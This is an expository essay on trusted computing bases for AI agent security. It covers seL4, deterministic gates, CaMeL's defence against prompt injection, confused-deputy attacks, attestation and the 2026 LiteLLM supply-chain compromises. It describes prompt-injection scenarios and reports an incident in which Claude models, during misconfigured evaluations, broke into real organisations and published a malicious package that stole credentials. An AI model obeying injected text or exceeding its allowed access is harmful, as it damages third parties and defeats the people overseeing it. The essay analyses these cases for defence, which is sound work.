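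Every system with a security policy has a TCB, but few have one that meets Anderson's requirements. A component belongs to the TCB, whatever its designers call it, if its worst possible behavior could make the policy fail. Anderson reasoned similarly that any program exempt from checking becomes part of the security apparatus, and so must be tamper-proof and small.

AIOS, a system for running AI agents, has a kernel that agents are supposed to ask for access to tools and storage. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentKernel* that agents hosted on the AIOS server share memory with this kernel and can bypass it. If so, the agents belong to the trusted computing base, because any one of them could break the access policy. Zou and colleagues are promoting a rival design, but anyone can check their claim against AIOS's published code.

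What belongs in the TCB also depends on the policy. Suppose the bookkeeping company requires a recorded approval for every deployment. The database of approvals is then in the TCB, because the broker would allow a deployment with a forged record. The AI monitor is outside the TCB because it can only block deployments, and the append-only log is outside too. If the policy is instead that no outsider can read the customers' accounts, the log may be in the TCB, because it keeps a copy of the agent's commands, which sometimes contain customers' data.

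Permission to change permissions is easy to miss. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that to find out whether a user called O'Hara could ever read a certain file, someone has to check whether he has access, whether he can change who has access, whether he can change who may make that change, and so on. At the bookkeeping company, the agent may lack permission to deploy without approval, but if the broker's rules are in the repository the agent edits, it could rewrite them. The rules file belongs to the TCB even though it looks like configuration, and the least trusted part of the system can then write to it.

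For this reason, it is risky to decide what belongs in the TCB using a definition from Christodorescu and colleagues, who describe it as a component or assumption that the attacker cannot influence. That is a good goal for a designer, but as a test it would exclude the rules file because the agent can alter it, and the company would overlook its worst problem.

### How engineers shrink it

There are four ways to reduce a TCB, and designers usually combine them. The company can isolate the broker on its own machine, so that a flaw in the customers' website does not reach it. It can make the broker mediate every deployment by removing other routes to the servers, including any stray tokens. It can move functions out of the broker, so that a separate program with a read-only copy of the records sends the notification emails and draws the charts. The company still trusts the email program to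 deliver notifications, but no longer to protect the key. Finally, it can verify what is left in the broker by reading it, testing it or proving it correct.

The seL4 operating system kernel is the best-known example of all four. In a conventional kernel, the software that controls a printer or a network card runs with full power over the computer, so a mistake in it can corrupt anything. In seL4, this software and the file system run as ordinary programs. That left a kernel of about 9,000 lines of code, which keeps programs apart in memory, shares out processor time, passes messages and checks *capabilities*, which are unforgeable tickets showing that the holder may use something.

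In 2009, its developers completed a machine-checked proof that this code behaves as its specification requires. Designing and writing the kernel had taken about two person-years. The proof took about 20, including the development of methods and tools that later projects could reuse. At that rate for 9,000 lines, a program of 250,000 lines would need more than 500 person-years. That estimate may be too low, since parts of a large program can interact in more ways, or too high, since tools have improved. Either way, the effort involved explains why the developers removed so much before they tried to prove anything.

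The 2009 proof took for granted the hardware, the code that starts the computer, some hand-written low-level code, and the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the processor. Later work removed the compiler from this list for some processors by checking the translated program directly. The proofs apply only to particular processors and configurations, so seL4 users still have to check whether their version is covered. Jing Zhang notes in *Right to History* (2026) that the proofs don't protect against physical attacks on the hardware.

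The specification must also be trusted. The proof shows that the kernel enforces whatever permissions its users set up. If the bookkeeping company gave its agent a capability for the broker's memory, seL4 would correctly let the agent read the key. With sensible permissions, the kernel would greatly reduce what the broker depends on. Faulty network software could delay the broker's messages, but it could not read the key, provided the hardware also limited which memory the network card could reach.

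### What agent designs list as trusted

Designers of AI agents have adopted the TCB vocabulary but disagree about what belongs in the TCB. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) proposes Trinity, a set of controls that keeps language models out of the TCB. *Agent libOS* (Yingqi Zhang, 2026) describes software that runs long-lived agents and controls their access to files, tools and other resources. Jing Zhang's PunkGo limits what agents can change and keeps a tamper-evident record of their actions. AgentKernel would supervise an agent's identity, inputs, memory and actions.

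| Source | Main parts listed as trusted | Place of language models |
|---|---|---|
| Dehghantanha and Homayoun | Sandboxes, brokers and input validators; storage for secrets; the system that indexes private documents | Inside: the model's weights and its system prompt (its standing instructions) |
| Bhattarai and Vu | A parser for proposed actions, a policy engine, a checker of information flows, tool adapters, an append-only log | Outside |
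| Zou and colleagues | An identity registry, a local kernel, three adapters, a checking facility in the Linux kernel, cryptography | The agent's model is outside, but two model-based classifiers are inside |
| Yingqi Zhang | The runtime's managers, the Python interpreter, the storage system, the host operating system, and the human operator when giving approval | Outside |
| Jing Zhang | The PunkGo kernel, with its log, permission checker and resource accounts | Outside |

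A system with a short list of trusted components can still have a large TCB, because papers differ in how many of the underlying layers they count. Bhattarai and Vu name five pieces of software but not the operating system that runs them. Yingqi Zhang counts the operating system, the interpreter and an administrator who can alter the database directly. Trinity also depends on an operating system, since an intruder who controlled it could rewrite the policy engine. Jing Zhang instead puts the hardware among the assumptions, and acknowledges that someone with full control of the host computer could rebuild the log. Jing Zhang also calls PunkGo's kernel "verified" but elsewhere lists machine-checked verification as future work.

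AgentKernel shows how a model can end up in a TCB that seemed to exclude it. Zou and colleagues' formal list of trusted parts contains no language model. But when they discuss limitations, they concede that the TCB includes two model-based classifiers, because these affect what content reaches the agent and which of its actions go ahead. They also concede that the TCB is large and that they have not minimised it.

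One of the two classifiers judges actions that AgentKernel's fixed rules leave ambiguous. Regardless of the result, a separate mechanism in the Linux kernel confines the tool to certain files and network addresses, within limits set when the agent received its identity. A mistaken approval could therefore let a tool misuse something inside those limits, but could not extend them. The classifier must be trusted to enforce a policy that actions match the user's intentions, but not a policy that tools stay within their outer limits.

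### Can a language model be a trusted component?

A language model is part of the trusted computing base whenever a wrong answer from it would break the policy. Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that a model can deserve that trust. They compare a model-based gate to a processor security feature that marks some areas of memory as data, so that their contents never run as instructions. The feature would be of little use if it worked only most of the time, because attackers would keep trying.

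If a gate stops 99% of forbidden requests and its errors are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63). Real attackers can do better by learning from each refusal, and a request that works once may work again. Christodorescu and colleagues add that nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy, and they consider building provable defences on such a component challenging and "perhaps impossible".

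Bhattarai and Vu argue that better training won't remove the problem. An agent's model usually receives the company's instructions, the user's request and the text of web pages as one stream of text. Nothing in that stream reliably marks where each part came from, because an outsider can imitate any wording or label. Even a well-trained model can therefore only guess from the content which parts are instructions and which are data. They present this as a theorem, but their proof sketch largely restates the premise that any learned boundary can be forged. They don't estimate how often forgery would succeed, so their argument rules out a guarantee but doesn't show that a model-based gate is useless.

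Their alternative, a deterministic gate, works in three steps:

1. The model proposes an action from a fixed list, such as "deploy version 212".
2. An ordinary program compares the proposal with the rules, using facts that the model cannot alter.
3. If the rules allow the action, a trusted adapter carries it out.

At the bookkeeping company, the program would check whether version 212 had passed its tests and been approved, and would ignore anything the agent wrote about the release being urgent. Bhattarai and Vu prove that no output from the model can make a correctly implemented gate carry out a denied action. This follows almost directly from the definition of a correct gate, so most of the work is in building a gate that meets it. They set targets for a trial, including blocking fewer than 5% of legitimate actions, but report no results.

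"Deterministic" means only that the same input always produces the same decision. A broker with a bug can be deterministic and still make the wrong decision every time. Similarly, an engineer can remove most of the randomness from a language model's answers without learning which ones are wrong. The gate's advantages are that its rules are short enough to read and that the facts it uses come from a source the attacker doesn't control. A million-line deterministic program that searched web pages for suspicious phrases would have neither advantage.

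Even a perfect gate allows unwise actions if its rules permit them. Suppose the agent deploys an approved and tested version on the last afternoon for filing tax returns, and the new version rounds sales tax incorrectly. The deployment broke no rules. The company could have a rule against deploying on filing days, but only if someone thought of it beforehand. Bhattarai and Vu accept this limit. They claim to prevent only actions that the policy forbids, and say that someone with permission to send email can still send harmful email through their gate.

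It is also hard to write rules for tasks that nobody knows in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on an entry in a list of software problems. The agent should be able to write in that entry's comment box and do nothing else. If the user next asks for a summary of the entry, the agent needs different permissions. A person could set them each time, but would soon tire of it. A language model could infer them from the request, but its mistakes would become part of the policy, and the deterministic gate would enforce them.

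A model can still help if its power is limited to refusing. At the bookkeeping company, a deployment must satisfy both the broker's rules and the AI monitor. If the monitor wrongly approves a deployment, the rules still apply as they would without it. If the company let the monitor excuse urgent deployments from the rules, the monitor would become part of the TCB. Agent libOS applies the safer pattern to people too, since a human approval cannot make up for a permission that the agent lacks. A monitor with a veto can still block legitimate work, so the company does trust it not to do that.

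### What CaMeL secures

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines language models with a deterministic gate to protect agents against prompt injection. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, CaMeL divides the agent's work between two models. A planner reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model extracts information from untrusted text but cannot give the planner instructions. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.

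Suppose an employee asks the agent to email the March total to the address in a client's letter. Before anyone opens the letter, the planner writes a program that opens it, has the second model find the address, calculates the total and sends the email. If an attacker has hidden an instruction in the letter to delete the accounts, the program contains no step that would carry it out. The attacker may still be able to change the extracted address, and the email would then go to the wrong person.

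CaMeL deals with this second danger by tagging every value with where it came from and how it may be used. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tagged values against a policy written as a small program. In this example, the policy might block an email if the address came from an outside document, unless the employee confirms it.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports reruns of CaMeL with these policies switched off, in which 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. Separating the two models was therefore not enough in these tests. Turning the policies on stopped every attack but also sharply reduced the agent's success at its legitimate tasks. This trade-off may not be inherent, because the paper also presents its own system, which it reports to be nearly as secure without that loss.

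Some cases are hard for any gate of this kind. In one, the user tells the agent to make a payment according to a document that an attacker has changed. The agent does as asked, and the money goes to the attacker. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that four independent systems leave much the same cases unsolved, and suggests that tracking the origin of information cannot solve them. The evidence is thin, because there are few such cases and one arises only because the test counted the agent's quoting of a hotel review as a successful attack. The payment example is still persuasive, because no origin tag can show whether the user was right to rely on the document.

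A user of CaMeL still trusts the interpreter, the tags, the policies and the tools. The user also trusts the planner to interpret the request correctly, and the second model to copy the address correctly when no attacker is involved. CaMeL removes the need to trust either model to recognise a malicious instruction. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) finds that this protection can fail when several agents work together, unless the messages between them preserve the distinction between instructions and data.

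### When smaller is not better

A small component that has been proved correct can still be harmful. Suppose the broker's only rule is to deploy any version marked "approved", and the agent can set the mark. One line of code could enforce this rule perfectly, but the company would have no protection. PocketOS had a similar problem. Its agent's token carried permission to delete the database, so even a flawless permission check would have allowed the deletion. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that AgentKernel's guarantees hold only if its policies are correct, and that they have not worked out who should write the policies or how to validate them.

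Shrinking a program can also move complexity into its settings. If engineers replace 5,000 lines of broker code with a 300-line program that reads 4,700 lines of rules, they haven't made the TCB smaller. The change may still be worthwhile, because rules in a simple language are often easier to check. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that designers who focus only on protection mechanisms, especially unbeatable ones, may become overconfident about the rest of the system.

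Small size also doesn't show that anyone has examined the code. A company might replace a large, widely used encryption library with 300 lines written by one of its own engineers. The new code is easier to examine, but until experts do so, there is better evidence for trusting the library, which many people have studied and attacked for years.

Adding a layer can make a TCB larger. Yingqi Zhang points out that turning on Agent libOS's optional graphical interface adds a lot of software to the TCB. The interface uses Electron, a framework for building desktop programs with web browser technology. All of Electron and the outside packages it needs must then be trusted, because they can reach the human operator's controls. If the company installed such an interface to show its approver deployments more clearly, a corrupted package might display one deployment and approve another.

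Whether a new layer enlarges the TCB depends on what the layer can do. An AI monitor that receives copies of the agent's commands and can only block them adds nothing to the TCB for the approval rule. If the same monitor ran on the broker's machine with administrator powers, an intruder who took it over could read the deployment key. A monitor that sends the agent's commands to an outside company adds that company to the TCB for the secrecy of whatever the commands contain. Giving each new layer a copy of what it needs to read and no power except refusal can often avoid such additions to the TCB.

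### Bug-finding by AI

A large TCB is riskier when attackers can easily search it for flaws. Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* quotes the security researcher Dino Dai Zovi, who argues that if AI makes flaws 10 to 100 times easier to discover and exploit, unnecessary exposure becomes a 10 to 100 times greater liability. Companies have often put off removing old software because nobody seemed likely to attack it soon, but that delay becomes more dangerous when finding a flaw takes days instead of years.

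The multiplier is a premise, not a measurement, and its effect depends on the number of flaws. Suppose a large TCB has 200 serious flaws, a small one has 2, and attackers have the same independent chance of finding each flaw within a year.

| Chance of finding any given flaw | Chance of at least one in the large TCB | Chance of at least one in the small TCB |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 87% | 2% |
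| 10% | Almost 100% | 19% |

If the attackers' search improves tenfold, the large system goes from being at moderate risk to one that will probably be compromised, while the small one remains fairly safe. After a hundredfold improvement, even the small system is in some danger, so its owner can't rely on size alone.

Defenders can use the same tools, and may be able to run them before releasing the software. A search that finds 90% of the flaws helps the owner of a system with 200 flaws, but still leaves 20 for attackers. A company with a small broker can hope to find every flaw, and may be able to prove that none of a certain kind remain.

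Unmitigated Risk adds a condition to Dai Zovi's advice: the owner must be able to prove that the small program is the one running. An attacker who replaces the bookkeeping company's broker with a lookalike gets the deployment key, even if two engineers read the original carefully. Checking which program is running requires evidence from outside the program, usually from the hardware, and the company then has to trust whoever made that hardware.

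## Secrets, credential brokers and hardware: trust that is moved

Anyone who knows the bookkeeping company's deployment key can replace the program its customers use, from any computer, until the company changes the key. The company therefore keeps the key with a broker, outside the agent's sandbox. But the broker needs its own key to prove its identity to whatever stores the deployment key, and someone has to keep that key safe too. Each safeguard depends on another in this way, from the broker to a vault, then a chip, and finally the firm that made the chip.

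### Following one key down

In a typical arrangement, the broker fetches the deployment key from a vault, a program that stores encrypted secrets and releases each one only to the programs on a list. The broker identifies itself by signing a message with a private key. The vault checks the signature with the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. The private key sits in a security chip that signs messages on request but never releases the key. The chip's manufacturer signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a genuine chip, so the vault can reject a key that an intruder generated in ordinary software.

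| Move | What the company gains | What it newly trusts |
|---|---|---|
| The broker takes the deployment key from the agent | A misled agent can't copy the key; the company can cut off the agent without changing the key; the broker records each use | The broker's code and rules, and the computer it runs on |
| The vault stores the key for the broker | One place to replace keys and see who fetched them; the broker holds the key only briefly | The vault's software, administrators and list of permitted programs |
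| A chip holds the broker's own key | Someone who copies the broker's disk doesn't get that key | The chip's design, internal software and source of random numbers |
| The manufacturer certifies the chip | The vault can tell a real chip from an imitation | The manufacturer's signing key, its factory and its handling of defective chips |

The company no longer relies on the agent to keep the key secret, but each move adds to what the company must trust, as the right-hand column shows. The moves are still worthwhile, because each makes a secret harder to steal or less useful to a thief. An intruder who controls the broker's computer can get signatures from the chip only until the company removes the intruder, whereas a copied key would keep working. The manufacturer can guard its signing key better than a bookkeeping firm could, though it also attracts more capable thieves.

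A vault can also issue credentials that expire. If a deployment credential lasts fifteen minutes, a thief who finds a copy in an old backup can't use it. But the company then depends on the vault to be running whenever someone needs to deploy.

All this fails if copies of the key stay behind. LiteLLM, a gateway that companies run between their own programs and the AI models they pay for, is a kind of credential broker because it holds the keys to those models. In March 2026, LiteLLM disclosed that its logs could include readable keys when a custom guardrail, a check that a customer adds to screen requests, returned the whole request as its result. Anyone with access to the logs could then read the keys. A check added for security could therefore spread the secrets that the gateway was supposed to keep in one place.

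A gateway that holds its owner's keys also needs secure authentication of its own, or anyone who can reach it can get in. Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, reports a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet, in which nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no authentication.

### The confused deputy

A broker that never reveals a key can still use it for the wrong request. The engineer Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), told a "nearly true story" of this kind of failure at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler there and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. When one customer named the billing file, the operating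 system let the compiler open it because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the records.

The customer had no right to write to the billing file. The compiler had no ordinary bug, since its code had been correct until Tymshare added the extra permission. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and the company that had installed it. When the compiler tried to open a file, it could not specify which authority it was using.

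Obvious repairs don't work well. The compiler couldn't refuse to write to all files in other directories, because customers had good reasons to send output there. Refusing the billing file by name would have meant listing every other sensitive file too, and updating the list whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

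The bookkeeping company's broker could make the same mistake. It holds keys for a test server and the live server, and one of the company's agents is allowed to use only the test server. If the broker checks only that it has a key for the requested server before deploying, the agent can reach the live server by naming it in a request. The key stays secret, and the log shows a deployment that the broker was authorized to make.

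An AI agent can itself be a confused deputy because it acts with an employee's authority while reading text from strangers. A customer's bug report might contain a planted instruction to reinstall an old software version with a known flaw. If the agent obeys, the broker receives a well-formed request from an agent it recognises.

### Tying authority to one request

Hardy proposed solving the problem with capabilities, the unforgeable tickets that seL4 also uses. A capability both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The compiler would have one capability for its statistics file, and each customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer who couldn't write to the billing file couldn't supply a capability for it, so the compiler would never need to inspect a file name.

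The bookkeeping company can do something similar for deployments:

1. The approver approves one version of the program, identified by its *hash*, a short fingerprint that software computes from every byte of it.
2. An approval service signs a ticket that contains the hash, the name of the live server and an expiry time half an hour away.
3. The agent passes the ticket to the broker.
4. The broker checks the signature and expiry time, computes the hash of the version it is about to deploy, and compares it with the ticket. If everything matches, it deploys the version and marks the ticket as used.

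The agent can no longer swap in another version after the approval, send the approved version to a different server, or repeat the deployment next week. The instruction in the bug report fails because nobody has issued a ticket for the old version.

The ticket doesn't help if the approver has approved a bad version or was given a false description of it. The company also now has to trust the approval service, because whoever controls it can issue a ticket for anything. And an agent with several valid tickets can still use one at the wrong time. If the approver has issued one ticket for an update and another for undoing it in an emergency, a stranger's false message that the update is failing might persuade the agent to undo it unnecessarily.

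This remaining problem is about influence more than permission. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave the first formal definition of what it means for a program to be free from confused deputy attacks. They relate it to information-flow integrity, which requires that untrusted data not affect trusted results. CaMeL's tags record where each value came from, which addresses that requirement in a way a ticket alone does not.

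Hardy also warned that some systems had added capabilities on top of their older mechanisms and suffered the disadvantages of both. If a company introduces tickets but leaves an all-powerful token in a forgotten file, like the one at PocketOS, it takes on the work of issuing tickets without getting the protection.

### How a chip vouches for a program

A ticket gives no protection if an intruder has replaced the broker that checks it, so the vault needs evidence of which program is requesting the deployment key. Three hardware features can together provide this evidence.

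*Secure boot* controls what a computer runs when it starts. The chip contains a small program that nobody can alter and a public key that the manufacturer or owner has installed. The program uses the key to check the signature on the next piece of software, and runs that software only if the signature is valid. That software checks the next piece in the same way, and so on up to the operating system.

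Many computers also keep a record of what they loaded. Before each program runs, the one before it computes its hash and sends it to a register in a security chip. Software can't write a value of its choice to this register. It can only extend it, which replaces the old value R with

R′ = H(R ‖ H(next program)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. The final value depends on every program in the sequence and on their order. A malicious program that loads third has already left its mark, and it can't restore the value that an honest third program would have produced, because nobody knows a practical way to find inputs that give a chosen hash. Engineers call the recorded value a *measurement*.

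A *trusted execution environment* protects a program while it runs. The processor encrypts the program's memory and stops other software, including the operating system and the cloud company's management software, from reading it. A confidential virtual machine is a trusted execution environment that protects a whole virtual machine.

*Remote attestation* lets someone elsewhere check the result. If the vault wants to give the deployment key only to the real broker, it goes as follows:

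1. The vault sends a random number that it has never used before.
2. The broker, inside its protected environment, creates a fresh pair of keys.
3. The processor signs a report containing the broker's measurement, the random number and the hash of the new public key.
4. The vault checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the processor's internal software is up to date, that the random number is the one it sent, and that the measurement is on its list.
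5. The vault encrypts the deployment key so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it.

Without the random number, an intruder could replay a report that the broker produced last month. An intruder could also forward a genuine report from the broker and receive the deployment key in the broker's place if the report did not contain the new public key.

### An agent in a confidential machine

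In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) apply these techniques to an agent that runs on a cloud company's computers, uses a model from one supplier and tools from others, and handles a customer's private data. They assume that an attacker may control all the cloud company's software. The obvious design gives each agent its own confidential virtual machine, but in their measurements such a machine took about 18 seconds to start, and the AMD technology they used allows only about 500 per server. Their system, Omega, instead puts many agents in one virtual machine and separates them with privilege levels that the processor enforces. A small trusted monitor has the highest privilege, followed by the software that manages agents, then the agents and models.

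AMD's security processor measures the monitor before the machine starts. The monitor then loads the firmware, which loads the management software. Omega measures both and continues only if the results match the reference values stored in the monitor. The graphics processor that runs the model produces its own attestation report, and relying on that report requires trusting the manufacturer, Nvidia. Omega includes the hash of that report in the one AMD's processor signs, so a customer can check both together.

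The customer does this once. For each task, Omega then measures what is new, including the input, the customer's policy and the answer, and combines these measurements with stored ones of the agent's code, the model and any add-on weights. The customer receives the answer with a report that identifies everything that went into it. A cloud company therefore can't charge for a large model while running a cheaper one, provided the customer knows the right measurement for the large one.

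The measurement identifies a model without evaluating it. If a supplier trained a model to favour its own products, the model's hash would still match the published value. A program with a serious bug also has a valid measurement, and so does a well-written agent that is reading a malicious web page. Bodea and colleagues assume that a component behaves according to its measurement once Omega has validated it, and they don't defend against a component that an attacker takes over afterwards. They do check agents' messages and tool calls against written policies, which limits the damage, but this is the same kind of gate that Bhattarai and Vu describe, and someone has to write its rules.

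For the bookkeeping company, attestation can show that the running broker is the one whose code two engineers read, but only if the measurement on the vault's list matches that code. Anyone who can edit the list can admit a different broker, and the chip's attestation of it will still be accurate.

### Attackers with access to the hardware

Omega depends on the hardware working correctly, and Bodea and colleagues exclude physical attacks. In October 2025, academic researchers published two such attacks, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, on protected memory in Intel and AMD server processors. The equipment for Battering RAM cost about $50, and the equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000. With TEE.fail, the researchers also obtained keys that processors use to sign attestation reports. Someone with such a key can produce a valid report for an unprotected machine. The researchers showed that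 this could also undermine Nvidia's attestation for graphics processors.

Intel and AMD replied that these products are not meant to resist physical attacks. Their documentation is consistent with this, but the guarantee may be narrower than customers expected, since many buy confidential computing so that they need not trust the cloud company. The processor may keep out a dishonest employee who has an administrator's password, but not one who can open the server. Customers therefore still have to trust the cloud company's locks, guards and hiring. A stolen attestation key makes this worse, because a machine anywhere can then produce a forged report. Unless the vault also checks which individual processors it is trusting, it depends on the physical security of every genuine processor of that type.

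### Splitting the trust

The company can also avoid placing all its trust in one party. In 1979, Adi Shamir described a way to divide a secret among several holders. A two-of-three scheme uses the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

As a small example, let the secret be 42, and do all arithmetic modulo 97, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 97. The company picks a random slope, here 30, and computes points on the line y = 42 + 30x:

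- The owner gets the point at x = 1, where y = 72.
- The chief engineer gets the point at x = 2, where y = 102, which leaves 5.
- The company's lawyer gets the point at x = 3, where y = 132, which leaves 35.

Any two of them can recover the secret. The owner and the engineer subtract their values to get the slope, 5 − 72 = −67, which is 30 modulo 97. The secret is the line's value at x = 0, which is 72 − 30 = 42. The owner alone knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 72 modulo 97. Every possible secret from 0 to 96 fits exactly one slope, and all slopes were equally likely, so the owner's share gives no information about the secret. Real schemes work the same way with much larger numbers. To require k holders instead of two, the company uses a curve that takes k points to determine.

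The assumption changes from "this party is honest" to "fewer than k of these parties collude", where a party controlled by an intruder counts as colluding. If each holder independently has a 1% chance of giving up a share through corruption or carelessness, a single holder of the whole secret exposes it with probability 1%, whereas a scheme that needs two of three shares exposes it with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The scheme also protects against loss, since the company can still recover the key if the lawyer's share burns. But the 0.03% figure assumes that the holders fail independently, so it doesn't apply if one administrator looks after all three holders' computers.

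Splitting a key into shares no longer protects it once the holders combine them. The program that combines the shares has access to the whole key, as did the program that created them. Threshold signatures avoid part of this problem. Each holder uses a share to compute part of a signature, and a program combines these parts without anyone assembling the key.

Two-person approval applies the same idea to actions. The broker might require tickets from two engineers so that neither could deploy alone. Both engineers still need to review the change, because a second approval adds little if each approves whatever the other has approved. The rule also assumes that the approvals come from different people.

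A public transparency log divides trust among many more people, most of them strangers to the company. Web browsers rely on such logs to supervise the authorities that issue certificates for websites. An authority that issued a false certificate for a bank could once hide it from everyone but its victims. Major browsers now expect each certificate to come with proof that its issuer submitted it to public logs, and the bank can search those logs for certificates it never requested. Each log's operator keeps the entries in a tree of hashes and regularly signs the top hash. Anyone can check that a new top hash includes all the earlier entries, so the operator can't quietly delete one. An operator could still show different versions of the log to different people, but they would discover this by comparing the hashes they received.

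The bookkeeping company could set its vault to accept only broker measurements that appear in such a log. An insider who wanted to install an altered broker would then have to publish its measurement first. The log wouldn't stop the insider, and it helps only if someone reads it and knows which entries the company approved.

### Closed tests that were open

Companies often move trust to a partner. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests that an outside firm, Irregular, had built. In each test, a Claude model was asked to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected, and neither company knew. The models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

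In September 2026, Anthropic added a fourth incident in an assessment of how the models had behaved. The four incidents involved seven test runs. Anthropic had first described the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that everything they found was part of the exercise. In the later assessment, Anthropic was more critical of the models and concluded that they tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real. It still held that none of the incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

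Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had depended mostly on one layer, the configuration of the test environment. The sentence about internet access in the instructions only described the intended configuration, so it was not a second layer, though it may have looked like one. When the configuration was wrong, the sentence was wrong too, and it gave the models a reason to treat real companies as fictional.

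Attestation would probably not have revealed the problem. A chip can confirm that a machine loaded the expected software and settings, but if the partner had recorded the expected values from a machine that was already misconfigured, every later machine would have matched. Trying to reach a public website from inside the sandbox before a run begins is more useful because it tests the isolation directly, though it can miss less obvious routes out. Anthropic now asks partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to keep the keys for its models outside the test environment.

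The search for incidents also needed checking. After an initial review of about 141,000 test runs, Anthropic found that it had missed a set of runs with internet access. The fourth incident was among them, and staff discovered it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

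In one of the incidents, a model published a malicious package in the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. According to Anthropic, the package stole credentials from the scanner, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems. A malware scanner is one of the worst places to store credentials because it will inevitably install malware.

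### When a security tool is the way in

Two incidents at LiteLLM in 2026 show the same weakness on a larger scale. The first began with Trivy, Aqua Security's free scanner for known software flaws. Many companies run it automatically whenever they build a new version of their software. In late February, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in the system that builds Trivy and took a powerful access token. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that the Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March, the attackers used the remaining ones to publish malicious versions of the scanner. These versions stole secrets from the computers they ran on while still performing the usual scan, so users saw normal results.

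LiteLLM's build system ran the scanner Trivy. On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which were available for about 40 minutes. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that all the build steps shared one environment, which contained the long-lived credentials for publishing releases. They believe the compromised scanner read those credentials. Scanning did not require them. If LiteLLM had run the scanner in a separate environment with only a copy of the code, it would have found no credentials for publishing releases.

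The build also fetched the current version of Trivy instead of a fixed one. Aqua Security recommends identifying such tools by their full hash, because attackers can move a version label to different code, as they did with 76 of the 77 labels on one Trivy component. A company that fixes the hash trusts the publisher once, when it chooses a version, instead of at every build, but it also gets security updates only when someone chooses them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* says that customers who used its official ready-made package were unaffected in March because that package fixed the versions of its components.

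LiteLLM then separated the stages of its build and tightened its controls, but in October attackers succeeded by another route. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack to 27 May, when someone accidentally published the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. The company noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. An attacker used the key 136 days later, on 10 October. The platform held an access token so that its agents could propose changes to code, but the token belonged to the owner of the company's account on GitHub, where it stores its code, and carried all the owner's powers. The attacker used this token to steal two engineers' tokens.

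LiteLLM normally required an authorised engineer to start a release and a special account, locked to a physical device in its office, to approve it. Earlier in the week of the attack, the company relaxed this rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release, because it wanted to release fixes faster. The attacker used one stolen token to start a malicious release, which came out on 21 October, and another to approve it. The relaxed rule was safe only if fewer than two engineers would collude. None did, but the release process required only two engineers' tokens, so one person holding both could meet the requirement.

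Keeping the stricter rule might not have protected the company because, as Wang points out, the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax or remove it. Since a single token could change the approval rule, its real threshold was one. Controls on another part of the release system held for a time. The attacker couldn't get a change approved there and had to use the owner's token to switch the controls off, which was more conspicuous. Even so, LiteLLM didn't discover the malicious release until a little over an hour after it became public.

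The attack spread quickly through the credentials that LiteLLM's users had stored on their own systems. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was trying stolen logins for Amazon's cloud service.

Checking the release's signature would not have warned anyone. By LiteLLM's account, its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so the signature was genuine. In November the company stopped storing a signing key. Its pipeline now proves its identity to an outside service and receives a certificate that lasts minutes, and a public log records the signature. Thieves no longer have a signing key to steal, but an attacker who controls the pipeline can still obtain a valid signature. The signature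 identifies the pipeline that produced a program but does not establish that the program was built from the code LiteLLM's engineers had reviewed.

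## Trusting the tools that built the checker

The two engineers at the bookkeeping company read the broker's source code, but the processor runs a binary, the file of machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source. If the compiler adds instructions that copy the deployment key, the engineers won't find them by reading the source. The hash on the vault's list won't reveal them either, because the company computed it from the same binary.

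Developers built the compiler with an older compiler, which was itself built with an older one. AI models now depend on their predecessors in a similar way, because developers train them on text, code and ratings that older models produced. The problem of trusting compilers is decades older and has a good solution, which we can use as a standard for judging what AI developers can do about trusting their models.

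### Thompson's compiler

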